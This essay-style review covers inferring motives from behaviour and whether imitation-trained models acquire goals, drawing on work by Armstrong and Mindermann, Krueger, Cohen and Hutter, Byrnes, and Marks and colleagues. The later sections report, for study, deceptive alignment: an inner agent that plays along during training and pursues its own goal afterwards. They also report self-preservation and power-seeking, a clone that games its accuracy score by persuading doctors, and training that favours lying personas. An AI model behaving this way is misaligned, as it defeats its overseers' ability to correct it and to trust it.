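Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the second assumption. They call the step from reward to behaviour a planner. A planner p takes a reward R and outputs a policy, and it contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. Their argument runs as follows:

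1. Suppose an observer knows the person's policy perfectly, including what they would do in situations that have never come up. Watching them for longer adds nothing.
2. The policy is the joint product of a planner and a reward, π = p(R). Behaviour therefore constrains the pair, not either part alone.
3. Every possible reward belongs to some pair that fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy.
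4. Preferring simple explanations does not rescue the true pair, because some badly wrong pairs are at least about as simple.
5. The observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or how they plan, and behaviour cannot supply them.

The pianist's choice between practising and resting is enough to show how the pairs work. Suppose now that she practises every time. All of these explanations fit:

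| Planner | Reward for practising | Reward for resting | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Practises |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Practises |
| Executing: practises whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Practises |

Each of these is plausible for a single decision. They resemble a person who wants to practise, a person who practises compulsively while longing to stop, and a person who practises out of habit. The anti-rational planner seems absurd when applied to someone's whole life, because it describes a person who always fails at everything they want. But it seems absurd because of what we already believe about people, and nothing we observe the person do contradicts the anti-rational explanation.

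The claim about simplicity uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Applying a planner to its reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The executing pair is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward, which makes it almost as simple as possible. Turning any pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, because an agent that minimises −R behaves exactly like one that maximises R.

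The true pair probably needs a longer program, since it has to record how strong each of a person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay, and changed it more for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this extra length but label it a conjecture. The argument also requires a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true pair is a single symbol. But the result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the true pair were the simplest, its negation would be only a few symbols longer, and such a small difference is a weak basis for deciding whether a person loves or hates something.

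A helper that guesses a person's motive wrong can serve her very badly. Suppose a household robot has to decide how the pianist spends her evening, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it always makes her practise, but resting has a reward of 1 for her and practising −1, it falls short of the best choice by 2, the largest possible amount. If it tosses a coin instead, it falls short by at most 1 on average, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals. For any policy a helper follows, there is a reward that behaviour alone cannot rule out and for which the shortfall is at least half of the worst possible.

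They also give a case in which looking inside the person might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only if he has the last two tens, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, having judged from his confidence that he will win. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, reading its code could show which motive it had, because one version would estimate the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's manner.

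Looking inside a program reveals its motive only if the observer knows what the program's internal quantities stand for. A variable named "cards" might hold something else, and neurons have no names. Anyone using linear probes to look for a motive inside a clone would likewise have to justify their interpretation of its internal quantities. A human observer could normally infer Alice's motive from watching her play a hand in which she could see Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human observers bring many assumptions about other people to the task.

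### Assuming something about how people err

People guess each other's motives with some success, so the practical question is which assumptions are good enough. The traditional assumption of perfect rationality is inaccurate, and perfectly rational behaviour is not especially informative about motives. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrators with known rewards and known biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They used simulations because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward. When the observer modelled the bias correctly, almost every type of irrationality could, at some strength, reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality did.

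One of their examples is a driver who wants to get past slower traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not speed matters to them. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges. The short-sighted driver's mistake therefore reveals how much they care about speed. With four possible rewards, an observer who watched a driver planning seven steps ahead typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. For a driver planning three steps ahead, the probability was about 50%.

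The benefit depends on having the right model of the demonstrator. When Chan and colleagues treated a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy, the inferences could be worse than if they had ignored the demonstrations. In a small grid, a short-sighted agent headed for a modest reward nearby because it could not see the larger one farther off. An observer who assumed noise concluded that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to do much better than assuming noise. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the observer cannot learn the type from behaviour alone. Adding more demonstrators does not change this, because a planner and reward with their signs reversed will also fit each demonstrator's behaviour.

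Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically how wrong the standard assumptions can be before the inferred reward misleads. Their results depend on what the engineers want from the reward:

- An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no margin for error at all.
- An observer who assumes noisy choices can be wrong about the amount of noise and still rank all policies correctly.
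- If the engineers only need the reward to have the right best policy, one common noise model also tolerates any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.
- None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor, or a wrong account of what actions lead to.

The last result is a problem for work on people. Much behavioural research suggests that people discount steeply over the near future and less steeply after that, which is not the pattern these models assume. People also have mistaken beliefs about what their actions lead to. In the pianist's case, c is her estimate of the chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad she thinks it would be. A value of 1.22 could mean a 10% chance of something she rates at 12.2, or a 50% chance of something she rates at 2.44. If her estimate is wrong, an observer who assumes that she knows the true risk will misjudge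 how much she minds a disaster.

Even with a correct model, a reward learned in one environment may be useless in another. Skalse and Abate proved that with noisy choices, every reward that fits ranks policies identically in the environment where the observer learned it. If the discount factor or the effects of actions then change at all, the rewards that fit include some that rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders. It may seem strange that a tiny change can do this. Take any function Φ of the situation and define a new reward

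R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run the added terms cancel, apart from the value of −Φ at the start, so the same behaviour is optimal under R and R′. Changing V in Cao and colleagues' formula has the same effect. But under a different discount factor γ′, each step leaves a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′), and nothing in the recordings limits the size of Φ. If γ is 0.90, γ′ is 0.89 and Φ is 1,000 in some state, the remainder is a bonus of 10 for going there, which would outweigh real rewards of around 1.

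These are worst cases. A method designed to favour small rewards would rarely choose a Φ of 1,000. Engineers may have good reasons to design it that way, but they would still be adding an assumption that didn't come from the recordings.

### Asking people why

The obvious way to learn why the pianist practises is to ask her. If she says it is because concerts terrify her, her answer strongly supports the fear explanation, which no amount of watching her practise could do.

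The usual rejoinder to asking a demonstrator about her motives is that her answers are behaviour too. Her planner, the process that turns her motives into actions, also produces what she says. She might hide a fear from an interviewer, exaggerate it to a friend, or be wrong about it. If the policy includes everything she would say, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it unchanged. The policy still fits an anti-rational planner, one that acts against her motives, if she also misreports what she wants. They add that people's accounts of themselves are unstable, citing studies in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their own values, and in which some participants reversed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. Chan and colleagues raise the same difficulty about using self-reports to test an inference method. If experimenters are wrong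 about the biases that affect the reports, the test will confirm their mistake.

The rejoinder is correct, but it shows only that statements need interpreting, not that they are worthless. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on fear and enjoyment. In an invented set of figures, 60% of frightened pianists would admit their fear if asked, and 5% of the others would claim a fear they didn't have. If she says she is afraid, the probability of fear rises to

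0.60 × 0.5 / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 92%.

If she denies it, the probability falls only to about 30%, since many frightened pianists would also deny it. Her answer is useful even though people often aren't candid. But the figures of 60% and 5% are assumptions about how fear affects what people say. Inferring a motive from speech requires such assumptions, just as inferring one from actions requires assumptions about planning. A doctor might be less willing to admit to a fear of lawsuits than a pianist is to admit to her fear, and an observer who used the pianists' figures for doctors would read too much into a denial.

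Comparing people's reports with their choices can partly test assumptions about how they choose. Morris and colleagues found that people's reports of what mattered to them agreed fairly well with weights estimated from their choices between homes or films. Those weights came from a model of how people choose, so the agreement supports the reports and the model jointly. It is still evidence, because the reports and the model are less likely to be wrong in ways that happen to match than either is to be wrong alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not address this kind of likelihood, because it concerns what behaviour can establish without any assumptions about people.

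### Whether a clone needs a reward at all

Behavioural cloning fits the policy directly and never infers a reward, so it avoids some of the ambiguity. A rational pianist who loves practising and an anti-rational one who hates it make the same choices in every circumstance, including when a concert is cancelled, so a clone that matched one would match the other. The functional definition of a motive concerns only how choices depend on outcomes, so by that definition the two pianists do not differ in any motive a clone could copy. Which of the two she is matters a great deal to someone who wants to help her, but not to someone who only wants to reproduce what she does. Skalse and Abate likewise accept that imitation does not require the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as the inferred ones help.

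The objection fails when the explanations agree only on the recorded cases. Cao and colleagues connect this to a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made of economic forecasting in 1976. People adapt their behaviour to their circumstances, so a model fitted to their behaviour under one set of regulations will go wrong when the regulations change. A forecaster has to know what people were trying to achieve to predict what they will do instead. A clone of the pianist is also fitted to behaviour under one set of circumstances. Once the promoter cancels the concert, she will practise 75% of the time if her motive is enjoyment and 50% if it is fear. The clone can produce either figure without a stored reward but, as in the invented hospital, a good fit to the recordings does not determine which.

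Bayes' rule makes the point exactly. After any set of recordings D,

P(fear|D)/P(enjoyment|D) = [P(D|fear)/P(D|enjoyment)] × [P(fear)/P(enjoyment)].

If every recorded evening preceded a concert, both explanations give D the same probability, and the first factor on the right is 1. The odds after a million evenings are therefore the same as before the first. A learner that initially assigned fear three times the probability of enjoyment would end with the same ratio, however well it predicted the pianist's behaviour.

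Methods that infer rewards have to make this starting preference explicit. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states. Engineers can read, dispute and replace such a rule. A cloned network also has preferences among the rules that fit its data, but nobody writes them down. They come from its architecture, the training procedure and any earlier training. They might favour a response to concerts, a fixed rate of 75%, or a rule that matches neither motive. Whether they favour anything like pursuing a goal is a separate question. In any situation that the recordings leave open, the clone's behaviour depends on those preferences as much as on the pianist.

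## Whether a good imitator acquires goals

A clone of the pianist might learn a fixed rate of practice, or it might learn to work towards a good concert. The second clone could do things the pianist never did, because it would look for whatever makes the concert go well. AI safety researchers have disputed for years whether training a system to imitate people could give it goals in this stronger sense. They are mostly concerned with goals that could lead to catastrophe, but the arguments also apply to ordinary motives, since a clone would have to learn either kind from the same records.

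### Krueger's argument

The AI researcher David Krueger set out the worry in 2019. His argument has four steps:

1. People's decisions come partly from planning. They picture what their options would lead to and choose accordingly.
2. A flexible learner that prefers simple explanations will reproduce those decisions by recovering something like the planning process, because a planner is a shorter description than a list of what to do in every case.
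3. The learner will not recover the process exactly.
4. The result may be a planner with aims that nobody wanted. Such a planner would probably seek things that help with almost any aim, such as money or staying switched on, and that could make it dangerous.

Krueger's example is a person who plans over a limited period and an imitator that learns the planning but not the limit. The demonstrator doesn't have to be human, as long as planning far ahead is a good model of how it decides. Krueger was very unsure how much the problem mattered.

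An invented example shows how a clone could fail to copy a demonstrator's time limit. A shopkeeper buys a machine if it will pay for itself within 12 months. Every machine in her records wears out within a year, so a clone that counts all future returns makes the same purchases. Both then consider a machine that costs £1,000, earns £20 a month and lasts ten years. The shopkeeper declines because it would earn only £240 in 12 months, but the clone buys it because it would earn £2,400 over ten years. The clone would also pay any price for a machine that never wore out, and it would treat the shop's closure in 30 years as a loss to prevent now.

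The second step is doubtful for the networks that engineers train. The driving clone that relied on its brake light fitted the recordings well but had not recovered the driver's reasoning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a more general reason for doubt in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Most language models are built on a type of network called a transformer. An ideal learner that considered every possible program would eventually find the process behind the demonstrations, but training a transformer can only produce the transformer that comes closest to that process.

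Byrnes gives the example of a program that teaches itself an Atari game over a million rounds of practice. A transformer could learn to copy the program's moves, but he doubts that one with fixed parameters could copy how the program improves. Similarly, he thinks language models can imitate "Joe today", or Joe after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not how that month changed him. Some researchers have reported transformers that learn to imitate a learning process, but Byrnes distrusts those results. If he is right, a clone might copy a doctor's fear of lawsuits without copying how a lawsuit produces that fear or how the fear fades.

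The fourth step works only if the clone's error lengthens or removes the shopkeeper's 12-month limit. A clone that shortened the limit to six months would be more timid than she is. A preference for simplicity gives some reason to expect the limit to disappear, because stating it makes the description longer. If stating it takes 10 extra bits, the learner starts out favouring the unlimited planner by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

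Now suppose the shopkeeper follows her rule 90% of the time, and her records include a few offers on which the two planners disagree. Each time she follows her rule on one of these offers, the odds shift towards the limited planner by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. After three such decisions, the odds still favour the unlimited planner by 1.4 to 1. After four, they favour the limited planner by 6.4 to 1. If the records contain no such offers, the odds don't change, as with the pianist's two motives.

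### Fitting the whole record

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced clone of human behaviour would very probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they did. A clone that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes towards good imitation.

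The point about extinction is stronger than the point about total control. People may have failed to take total control because they lacked the means, and a clone that works quickly and in many copies could have means that no person has had. But a clone that used them to kill everybody would still be a poor imitation of almost anyone.

In their version of Krueger's argument, achieving something optimally is a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. A clone that sees people do a task very well may therefore model them as doing it optimally. On this view, the optimal way to do most things involves taking control of all the resources that might help.

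Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its data. If most of the data shows people acting in ordinary human ways, an explanation in which they become perfect optimisers in a few special contexts is more complicated than one in which they are human throughout. Nobody could avoid this by collecting only optimal actions, because people generally can't tell which actions are optimal. The argument they are answering also uses "optimal" in two senses. An author who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is working very hard by human standards, but is easy to distinguish from one who takes over the world to make sure the paper is good.

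This rules out the perfect optimiser, but Krueger's own example is harder to dismiss. A clone that drops a planning limit need not switch between human and superhuman behaviour, because it applies one rule everywhere, and that rule is simpler than the true one. Cohen and Hutter consider explanations that are only a small edit away from the truth, and reply that an advanced learner will make the edit if it improves the fit. In the shop, that requires about four decisions on which the two planners differ. Training data drawn from a large share of all human writing surely includes many people turning down distant gains, but one shop's accounts may include none.

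### A planner inside a predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made a related argument in 2023 that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means has the ability to reason that way somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter complete the argument by adding that this inner reasoner will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and so will try to control them.

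The first objection is that a clone needs only human-level planning. People plan fairly well and a little lazily, and the clone has to simulate that kind of planning to predict them. A planner that considers every available resource would not obviously help the clone predict them.

Their other objection is that a planning routine only produces a plan. It takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions lead to, and works out which actions to take. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The routine works out which keys to press, but no computers get made unless something presses them, and the argument gives no reason to think that any part of the clone would.

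Cohen and Hutter allow one exception. Running any program writes values into a computer's memory. If the actions available to a planner consisted of writing values into that memory, computing a plan could also carry it out. But a clone's planner doesn't need those actions, because the people the clone predicts don't act by writing to its memory.

The reply works for plans that stay inside the clone, but engineers often connect a clone's output to the world. Suppose a bookkeeper has been secretly moving small sums into her own account. A clone trained on her keystrokes simulates her planning and predicts the next keystroke of the theft. If the clone has taken over her job, software executes that keystroke and the money moves, whether or not the clone has an aim of its own.

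The remaining danger is therefore a human plan carried out with human skill. Cohen and Hutter make a similar point about a story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to believe that it is a superintelligent AI and acts the part. A clone imitating such a story's author would write only what a human could write. No author knows how to take over the real world, so the text would not contain a plan that works. But a clone could still do harm that people know how to do, such as writing a threatening email or, if it imitates a bookkeeper, probably stealing.

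### A hidden agent that plays along

The deceptive-alignment argument concerns a system that behaves well during training in order to pursue other aims afterwards. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the possibility in 2019, using examples from reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter complain that people cite the paper as if it covered every kind of training, and they write out a version for imitators:

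1. A network could imitate people by simulating what a person would do and putting that out.
2. A different network could contain an agent with a goal of its own, which decides what the network puts out.
3. This agent believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs in training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
4. It therefore imitates people during training, so that its parameters stay as they are, and acts on its goal later.
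5. Both networks fit the records equally well, so training might produce the second.

Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might happen, not that it was the likelier outcome.

Cohen and Hutter doubt that the agent would have these beliefs. They argue that training would keep an inner agent only because it helped to predict people. To do that, the agent needs to understand the computation around it, which ends when the prediction is complete. Information flows from the world into the network, and the agent never sees anything flow back. It doesn't need to believe that it will exist after the next update, or even to have a view about what "it" is. Cohen and Hutter use similar reasoning against Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a good predictor needs a goal-directed part to direct its attention, and that this part might seize resources to predict better.

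The training text for language models includes plenty of writing about how language models are trained and deployed, and a model has to represent the relevant facts to predict that writing. It doesn't need a part that applies those facts to its own outputs, so the training objective doesn't particularly favor the third step. But the missing beliefs are more readily available to a language model than to a clone trained only on chess moves.

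Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the agent could protect itself. Some part of the network has to simulate people, and during training the agent's only useful job is to approve what that part produces, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore replace the agent with a constant "yes" and use its parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. An agent that must always approve cannot steer how its parameters change. If it shared its parameters with the simulation, its own abilities should still decay, just as a network would lose its ability to identify musicians if engineers kept training it only on pictures.

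A small calculation suggests that the decay could be slow. Let h be the probability that the simulation gives to the recorded action, d the probability that the agent would give it if it followed its own goal, and g how far the agent lets the simulation through. The network's probability for the recorded action is

p = g·h + (1 − g)·d, with g = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The number z is the agent's internal setting. Training changes it in proportion to the slope of log p, which is

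(h − d)·g(1 − g)/p.

With h = 0.7 and d = 0.1, the slope is 0.375 when g is one half. When z is 10 and the agent approves almost everything, the slope is about 0.00004, nearly ten thousand times smaller. This route would therefore put almost no pressure on an agent that reliably approved the simulation. Something else would have to remove it, such as the common practice of shrinking all parameters slightly at every step. On the other hand, a fixed g of 1 fits the records at least as well, so the calculation gives no reason why training would build such an agent in the first place.

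Cohen and Hutter say that this part of their case is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Their case relies more on the point about beliefs, which depends less on such details.

Both points assume that engineers score the clone against fixed records. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that if they instead use what happens after deployment as a training signal, selecting for low error creates pressure to steer the world. Suppose a hospital tests two versions of a medical clone that suggests orders to doctors, and scores each by how often the doctor's final order matches its suggestion. The first version suggests what the doctor would have ordered anyway in 80% of cases and persuades the doctor to follow its suggestion in a tenth of the rest, so it scores 82%. The second suggests what the doctor would have ordered in only 75% of cases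 but persuades the doctor in 40% of the rest, so it scores 85%. The hospital keeps the second version because its greater persuasiveness more than makes up for its less accurate predictions.

### The motives that remain

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction, so a clone could still be spiteful, greedy or afraid, as plenty of people are. Their argument supports the view that a clone would copy such motives. Their ideal clone is indistinguishable from a person, so in the invented hospital it would have to order fewer scans once nobody could sue, as the doctors would. Training on the old hospital's records alone cannot guarantee such a clone.

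*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) starts from the same premise but reaches a gloomier conclusion. Humans are agents, so a system that imitates human text imitates agents, and we should expect it to absorb malicious behaviour and the full range of human goals, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power. Its operators can't foresee every context or every character it might imitate, so getting it to behave well in all of them is an open problem.

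The two papers conflict less than one would expect from their titles. Humans normally want to survive and gain influence, and a clone with those motives could do great damage without ending humanity. But a model trained on the writings of both tyrants and nurses has to represent the motives of both, and the argument from imitation alone is not enough to determine which of them, if any, would guide the model when it works under its own name.

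Imperfect imitators also fall outside Cohen and Hutter's argument, which is about advanced systems that imitate well. Most of the clones in the experiments on robots and games did not imitate well. They froze, repeated themselves or followed the wrong cue. Such failures can do harm even if the system has no goal. The claim that a takeover would be a poor imitation also gives little reassurance about a system known to imitate poorly.

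The largest gap concerns further training. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners and other long-term planners, which engineers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They regard those planners as a serious extinction risk and want regulators to treat imitators separately. But developers usually train a language model with reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict text, so a finished assistant belongs partly to each category.

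### Whether imitation survives further training

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes calls pretraining a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context. He argues that nothing similar happens in people, because hearing a word and saying it involve different signals in the brain, and people imitate each other only when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing a person they admire do it, but is less likely to if they despise the skateboarder.

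Byrnes says that when a current language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that a human would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. "Human-like desires, habits, and beliefs" come with the behaviour, he argues, because they underlie it in people. This is a direct claim that imitation copies motives, but the reason he gives is incomplete. Fear of lawsuits also underlies the doctors' orders, and the averaging clone reproduces those orders without the fear. Imitation is more likely to copy a motive when the text shows people acting on it in many different circumstances, because one motive then explains behaviour that would otherwise take many separate rules.

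Byrnes supports the figure of 99% with a guess about a model that has to produce a difficult proof:

| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| Pretraining on text | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| Reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers | 30% |

On these numbers, pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%. But most of that gain comes from learning to write sentences at all. Someone who wanted the proof would care more about the rise from 0.1% to 30%, all of which comes from reinforcement. The same applies to motives, because a small shift in probability is enough to change what a model does if it could already act either way after pretraining.

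Byrnes uses imitation to explain why language models seem mostly nice. People who are kind in ordinary text don't usually turn into callous schemers as soon as it benefits them, so a model that copies their kindness will usually stay kind in those situations too. He adds that models don't always generalise as people do, and mentions the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

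He then describes how further training might change what the model inherited. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after pretraining 60% of a model's conduct is nice and would stay nice, 2% is nice only until betrayal is advantageous, and 38% is rude or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes the last group, but raters can't tell the first two apart, so their ratio stays at 30 to 1. Training on task success rewards whatever works. If the treacherous conduct succeeds three times as often as the reliably nice conduct, the ratio falls to 10 to 1, and another round of the same strength would bring it to about 3 to 1.

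Byrnes's evidence for that last stage came partly from theory and partly from users' reports that newer reasoning models lied and cheated more. He suspected that some of the cheating came from faulty training tasks that developers could fix. Researchers have begun to replace such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for identifying which pressures in reinforcement training make a given trait more common, and reports tests of it on several models and training set-ups.

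In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the argument to superintelligence. He thinks an AI can do impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism. In his view, an AI that imitates people isn't ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates aren't, but one that searches is, because the search ignores anything its goals leave out. Byrnes believes that imitation can't take a system far beyond what humans already know. He concludes that developers who want superintelligence will either add enough consequentialism to language models to outweigh the imitation, or switch to another kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation. He expects them to switch, and in *My AGI safety research* (2026), published in December, he still names a brain-like learning algorithm, different from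 language models and more powerful, as his main concern.

A reader of the essay objected that people are consequentialists too. Humans invented writing and science by pursuing what they wanted, and their social instincts kept most of them from being ruthless. A model that started by imitating humans might pursue goals in the same restrained way, even after reinforcement had made it much more capable. Byrnes replied that a system that keeps learning for centuries without human input needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, and that this standard will matter more, and pretraining less, as the system learns.

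His reply is persuasive about the very long run, if the standard itself contains nothing human. It is less persuasive about a model that has learned from much of what people have written and then had only months of reinforcement. How much of the demonstrators' character survives in such a model depends on how strongly the later training selects against it, which experimenters can measure.

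## How language models learn from authors with many motives

In pretraining, a language model imitates millions of demonstrators at once. Its training text includes novels, court filings, forum arguments and product reviews, and nearly every document came from someone who wanted something. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what sort of author wrote it.

### A mixture over authors

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats a document as the result of two draws: a hidden context, and then the words given that context. If the hidden context is the author's motive, m, the best prediction of the next piece of text is

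P(next|text) = Σ P(m|text) · P(next|m, text).

The sum runs over all possible motives. P(m|text) is the probability that the author has motive m, given the words so far, and P(next|m, text) is the probability of the continuation if the author has that motive.

Suppose that 20% of book reviewers envy the author. Each sentence by an envious reviewer is harsh with probability 0.6, and each sentence by any other reviewer is harsh with probability 0.1. The probability that a review's first sentence is harsh is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. If the first sentence is harsh, the probability that the reviewer is envious is 0.12/0.20, or 60%.

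| Text so far | Probability of envy | Probability that the next sentence is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| One mild sentence | 10% | 15% |
| One harsh sentence | 60% | 40% |
| Two harsh sentences | 90% | 55% |

A model that learned these figures would write some reviews as an envious person and most as somebody else, rather than blending them into an average reviewer who is harsh a fifth of the time in every review. It would use its own opening sentences as evidence of who is writing, in the same way as the clone that replaced anxious and calm doctors.

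Harsh sentences also cluster when a book is bad, so the hidden variable that the model tracks might be the book's quality rather than the reviewer's envy. As with the pianist's motives, telling the two explanations apart requires varied circumstances. For example, envious reviewers might attack bestsellers and be kind to books that flopped. A model that had learned this pattern would soften an envious review once the prompt mentioned poor sales, and within that review it would pass the test for a copied motive.

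In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even though they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 short articles with no author labels. The articles it then generated matched the three types of author in roughly equal shares, and a linear probe could identify the type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. Starting the network in the average internal state for the first type made it write that type's statements 89% of the time. The network could therefore write articles that fit one consistent set of beliefs, even though its output as a whole was inconsistent.

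Radford and colleagues found a similar result with real reviews in a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and forcing that unit to an extreme value set the tone of the reviews the network wrote. However, tone is easy to detect from a review's wording, and the experiment does not show that the network could tell an envious reviewer from a disappointed one.

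### Which errors cancel

A setting called temperature partly determines how much of a minority's motive appears in a model's output. At temperature 1, the model chooses each continuation with the probability it has learned. Near temperature 0, it almost always chooses the likeliest one, so a minority's motive stays hidden until the context makes that motive the best guess. The invented review model would then always open mildly, and each mild sentence would make envy less probable. But if a user supplied two harsh sentences, the next would have a 55% probability of being harsh, and the model would write only harsh sentences from then on.

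A clone trained on many demonstrators can also outperform all of them. For *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models on records of online chess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that low temperature was necessary in a simplified setting where every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied each answer. In that setting, a perfect clone reproduces the average of the demonstrators' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote usually goes against any particular blunder. The gain in chess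 came mostly from a few critical positions. The researchers suspect that the moves of the 1500 model's players were too alike. They measured less variety in those games, though only in positions common enough to compare.

Later work clarified the role of independent errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on paragraphs about fictional people and places by 100 simulated authors. Each author got only 20% of the facts right and made random errors on the rest. At temperature 0, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 authors gave the correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

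Real people's mistakes are not scattered like this. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, and a vote cannot remove an error that most voters make. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the algebra for averaging N estimates. If every estimate has the same expected error b, the average has it too, however large N is. If the errors around b have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

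σ²/N + ((N − 1)/N)ρσ²,

which never falls below ρσ² when ρ is positive.

Suppose reviewers score books out of 100 and, on average, give 5 points too few because they fear looking easily pleased. Their individual scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10. If the variations are independent, averaging the scores of 100 reviewers reduces the standard deviation to 1 but still leaves the expected score 5 points too low. If the variations have a correlation of 0.5 between any two reviewers, the standard deviation falls only to about 7.

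Motives should follow the same rule. One reviewer's grudge against a publisher and another's loyalty to it will tend to cancel out, but a fear of looking gullible won't if most reviewers have it. Sampling at low temperature can exaggerate the effect of a common motive. For example, the doctors in the invented hospital scan 70% of uncertain cases, so a clone that always took the most likely action would scan all of them.

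Who writes about what matters as well. Abreu and colleagues weight each author i by g(i|x), the probability that a text on topic x came from that author:

f̄(y|x) = Σ g(i|x) fᵢ(y|x).

When people write mostly about what they know, these weights favour the best-informed author on each topic, so the model can be more accurate overall than any of its authors, even if their errors don't cancel out. The researchers measured factual accuracy, but the weights would work the same way for motives. If envious reviewers wrote half of all reviews of bestsellers, the chance that a review of a bestseller opens harshly would rise from 20% to 35%, even though envious people were no more common overall.

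### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) addresses which of these motives, if any, an assistant will have when it works under its own name. All three authors work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On their account, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

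They credit the idea to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, among others. Janus described pretrained models as simulators in 2022. On that view, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises, a model can produce a knowledgeable physician or a paranoid conspiracy theorist, depending on the prompt, without being either. The newer account adds that post-training gives one character a privileged place.

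In terms of the mixture, post-training changes the weights on possible characters. If engineers reward the reply y to a request x, the weight on each character changes roughly as

P(m|x, y) ∝ P(m) · P(y|m, x).

Training a language model on a reply makes characters who would naturally give that reply more probable, along with whatever else those characters tend to do. Suppose a developer wants the Assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to answer "I don't know" when asked about them would protect them, but the answer is false, so this training favours characters who are willing to lie. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend training the Assistant to say that it can't disclose them.

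An assistant could therefore acquire hidden motives that nobody intended it to have. Engineers choose the replies it learns from, but the network may adopt the motives of the people who usually write such replies. Anthropic's *assistant axis* acknowledges that even those shaping the Assistant don't fully know who it is, because its personality depends on countless associations in the training data.

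The formula is only an approximation. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for operating software tools, in addition to reweighting existing characters.

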